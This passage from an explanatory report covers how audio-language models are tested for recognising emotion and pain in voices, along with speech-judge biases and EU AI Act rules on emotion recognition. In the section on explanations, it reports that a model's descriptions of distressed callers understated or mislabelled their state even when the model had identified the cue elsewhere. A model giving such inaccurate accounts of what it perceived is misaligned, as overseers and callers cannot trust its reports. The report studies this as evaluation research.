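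However, an action is clearly wrong only if the rule it breaks is clear. Mangla notes that readers may disagree about the sobbing call, and a customer who wants to pay forty dollars might resent a review. Volunteers who tried the same calls followed the words more often for quiet states than for alarm (26% compared with 7%), so some of the contrast probably comes from the calls themselves.

On emotional calls, the four leading systems had a gain of 0.33 when the scenario included a rule for responding to the caller's state, and zero when it didn't. A rule such as "if the caller sounds distressed, offer a review" makes the decision a recognition task. Without one, the system has to work out how to respond to the distress, which is a large part of affective competence. When Mangla gave one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, both a rule and a written description of the voice, the model's share of correct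 actions on emotional calls that had lacked a rule rose from 40% to 83%.

Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' scores by 0.04 and perfect decisions by 0.28. The estimate for hearing is probably too low for calls in general, because the benchmark favours cues that models can hear. For 247 of the 309 clips scored, a Gemini model, not a person, judged whether the cue was clear enough to include. The leading systems recognised 35% of 39 cues that people had validated, and the volunteers recognised 75%, after correction for guessing. The Gemini model had rejected most of these 39 cues.

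For the human comparison, about 20 volunteers chose actions in a browser game. On the calls they answered, they scored 0.27 higher than the pipeline and about the same as Gemini 3.7 Flash. They overreacted to 21% of ordinary calls and wrongly followed the words on 18% of calls that needed protection, so their errors were much more balanced than the systems'. But they hadn't seen the rules, they knew from the game that the voice decides the right move, and one person gave almost a quarter of the answers. The results show that untrained people can use the voice in these decisions, but they can't support a ranking of people against the best systems.

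### Whether an explanation shows what the model used

Asking a model to explain its label seems like an easy way to check whether it understood the speaker. *Beyond Classification* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) trained a model to give reasons along with the emotion. With explanations that quote the speaker instead of labels alone, its score rose from 18.6 to 58.6 on IEMOCAP and from 47.9 to 54.1 on MELD.

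These are useful gains, but the explanations say little about the voice. A text model, Gemma 2, wrote the training examples from the transcript and the correct label, without access to the recording. For an angry "It's eleven o'clock", it would have had to find a reason for the anger in words that contain none. The tests of explanation quality check whether the quotes match the transcript and support the label, so an explanation could get full marks without mentioning how anyone sounded.

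A model's description of a voice can also be less accurate than the label it picks. Mangla had Gemini 3.7 Flash write a one-sentence description of the caller before it acted. In the emotional calls where it then followed the caller's words, 30 descriptions understated, denied or mislabelled the caller's state. One described a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary". In 22 of those 30 cases, the model had picked the right cue in a separate multiple-choice question.

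Models that rate speech quality have a related problem. Developers use these "speech judges" to compare and sometimes train voice systems. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), Huo, Mehta and colleagues played pairs of clips to five judges and 15 listeners. The emotional clips came from ESD, with the same speaker, sentence and loudness in each pair. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first clip, with ties counted as half.

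| Comparison | Judges (%) | Listeners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happy against neutral | 53 | 41 |
| Sad against neutral | 40 | 22 |
| Louder against original | 58 | 61 |
| Richer wording against concise wording | 71 | 55 |

The judges' written reasons rarely named the feature that had changed. Human listeners also preferred louder clips, so that bias isn't peculiar to models. Three of the five judges clearly favoured happy speech, which listeners on average did not, though only 15 of the pairs the listeners heard compared happy with neutral speech. These judges respond to the emotion in a voice, but they treat cheerfulness as a sign of quality. A voice assistant trained on such ratings might sound cheerful with a distressed caller.

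### From one vocal state to others

Pain changes the loudness and pitch of a voice, as emotion does, so a model that recognises emotion might also detect pain. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with recordings of 51 people, most of whom had a hand in ice-cold water for at least part of the session. They read sentences with neutral content and said their pain ratings aloud. Ratings of 4 or more out of 10 counted as pain.

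The "comparison" columns in the table are for a different task, in which the model heard one person read the same sentence twice and had to pick the clip with more pain. In one version, the prompt also gave measurements of each clip, such as its pitch and loudness, as text. All figures are balanced accuracy, also called unweighted average recall, and guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Neutral sentence (%) | Spoken rating (%) | Comparison, audio only (%) | Comparison, audio and measurements (%) | Comparison, measurements only (%) |
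|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 82.2 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 99.2 | 40.9 | 71.6 | 84.6 |
| gpt-realtime | 49.6 | 98.9 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 50.2 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 69.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.8 | 98.8 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 68.3 | – |

The models detected pain very well when the speaker stated it, but did no better than chance from the voice alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about three times chance on the seven emotions in VocalAffectBench, so its ability to recognise acted emotion evidently didn't carry over to detecting pain in the voice. Most of the models almost always answered "no pain" to the neutral sentences, but OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the clips without it.

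The recordings contain some evidence of pain. A conventional classifier using 88 acoustic measurements scored 65.7% on speakers it hadn't trained on, and a probe on the first block of Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder scored 74.1%. That block has barely processed the sound, so the probe mostly confirms that the information is in the recording. The information became harder to recover in later layers.

For some models, detecting acoustic features wasn't the main obstacle. When two copies of a clip differed greatly in pitch, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the higher one every time, and it did nearly as well with loudness. It could also use such features in written form, since adding the measurements as text raised its comparison score by 30 points. However, the researchers had done part of the task by selecting measurements associated with pain. The models also did better with the measurements alone than with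 both the measurements and the audio, so the audio seems to have interfered.

It isn't clear that people would do much better. Three listeners identified the exaggerated changes in pitch and loudness almost perfectly, but Li and colleagues didn't ask them to judge pain. The contrast with emotion may also come from acting, because someone portraying anger is trying to convey it, while someone reading a sentence with a cold hand has no reason to convey pain. Testing the models on actors who portray pain in the same sentences would help separate these explanations. Either way, a high score on acted emotion is poor evidence that a model would notice a patient in pain.

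### From representing an emotion to having one

The emotion neurons are a functional representation of emotion, since they respond to it and affect the model's answer. Whether the model has any felt experience in that state is a separate question.

Recognising an emotion does not show that the recogniser has it. A doctor can recognise that a patient is frightened, and act on it, without being frightened. The anger in these experiments belongs to the speaker, and a model needs only information about that anger to answer correctly. The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in a text model are somewhat closer to an emotion of the model's own, because they also influence how the model behaves. That could justify talking about emotions in a functional sense, but there is no agreed test for whether such states are felt.

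Recognition accuracy can't show whether a model has emotions. A model could score perfectly and feel nothing, and a score at chance wouldn't rule out feelings, since some people have emotions but are bad at recognizing them in voices.

Zhao and colleagues warn against treating their results as validation of inferences about mental states. Finding a neuron that reliably affects the label "anger" does not show that the label reliably describes what the speaker feels, especially since voices may not reveal felt emotion.

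### What accuracy is still good for

Label accuracy is still useful because it takes little effort to measure and lets researchers compare many models on the same clips. It also predicts results on more demanding measures to some extent. In VoxParity, ranking the systems by how often they recognised the cue gave much the same order as ranking them by their gain over the words-only pipeline (rank correlation 0.79).

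Agreement was weaker on whether a given system used the audio at all. If recognising at least half the cues had counted as a pass, the verdict would have changed for 8 of the 23 systems.

Failure on clear cases is particularly informative. If a model can't tell a shouted sentence from a calm one when the only options are "angry" and "neutral", nobody should trust it with a distressed caller until further tests explain the failure. The explanation may be harmless. Three systems passed the words-only test despite naming fewer than half the cues, and one of them had lost marks mainly for how it formatted its answers.

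### Emotion monitoring in a call centre

Suppose a company uses a model to flag calls in which an employee sounds angry. Of 1,000 calls, 50 contain an angry employee. The model catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, which gives 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. A manager who reads only that the tool "detects 80% of angry calls" may not realise that seven out of ten flags are wrong. An employee could lose a bonus because of a false flag.

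Customers face a different risk because a tool could work well on those who shout but overlook those who have quietly given up. Models often miss mild frustration, and even the leading systems in VoxParity tended to respond to the literal words after recognising confusion or resignation.

The EU's AI Act treats call-centre employees and customers differently. Point (f) of *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. According to CMS, in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the European Commission's guidelines give tracking call-centre employees' anger as an example of a banned use, while tracking customers' emotions falls outside the ban. The law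 firm Wiggin notes an exception for staff training, provided that the results don't reach the people who decide on assessments and promotions. A single tool often analyses both parties' speech, as UC Today pointed out in *EU AI Act Shock*, so a company may have to switch off part of the tool.

The Act classifies the emotion recognition it permits as high-risk. The requirements for such systems include risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

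One duty that wasn't postponed requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement uses. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Emotion Recognition & Biometric Categorisation Disclosure*, a summary on the compliance site myctrl.tools.

The rules depend on what a system infers and what data it uses. *Recital 18*, in a copy published by DATUREX, defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The workplace ban also doesn't cover software that infers emotion from written text. It is less clear how the ban should apply to an audio-language model that receives the voice but bases its answer on the words, and the answer alone doesn't show which of the two it used.

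The Act also gives scientific reasons for the ban. *Recital 44* says that emotional expression varies between cultures and situations and even within one person. It criticises emotion recognition systems for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The test results support at least the last criticism, since the same model can do far better on one collection than on another. But the recital also cites the systems' intrusiveness and the imbalance of power at work and in education. A more accurate model would still be intrusive and would not reduce the employer's power.

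### What to report before claiming competence

A report that claims affective competence for a model should state:

- whose judgement the labels record, and how often listeners agree with them;
- how the model does when the words stay the same and only the voice changes, compared with a system that has only the transcript;
- which decision or response the test required beyond a label, and whether the prompt gave a rule for it;
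- how often the model overreacts to calm speech, as well as how often it misses distress;
- how people did on the same recordings, with the same information;
- which states, languages and kinds of speaker the test covered, and whether the speech was acted, synthetic or natural.
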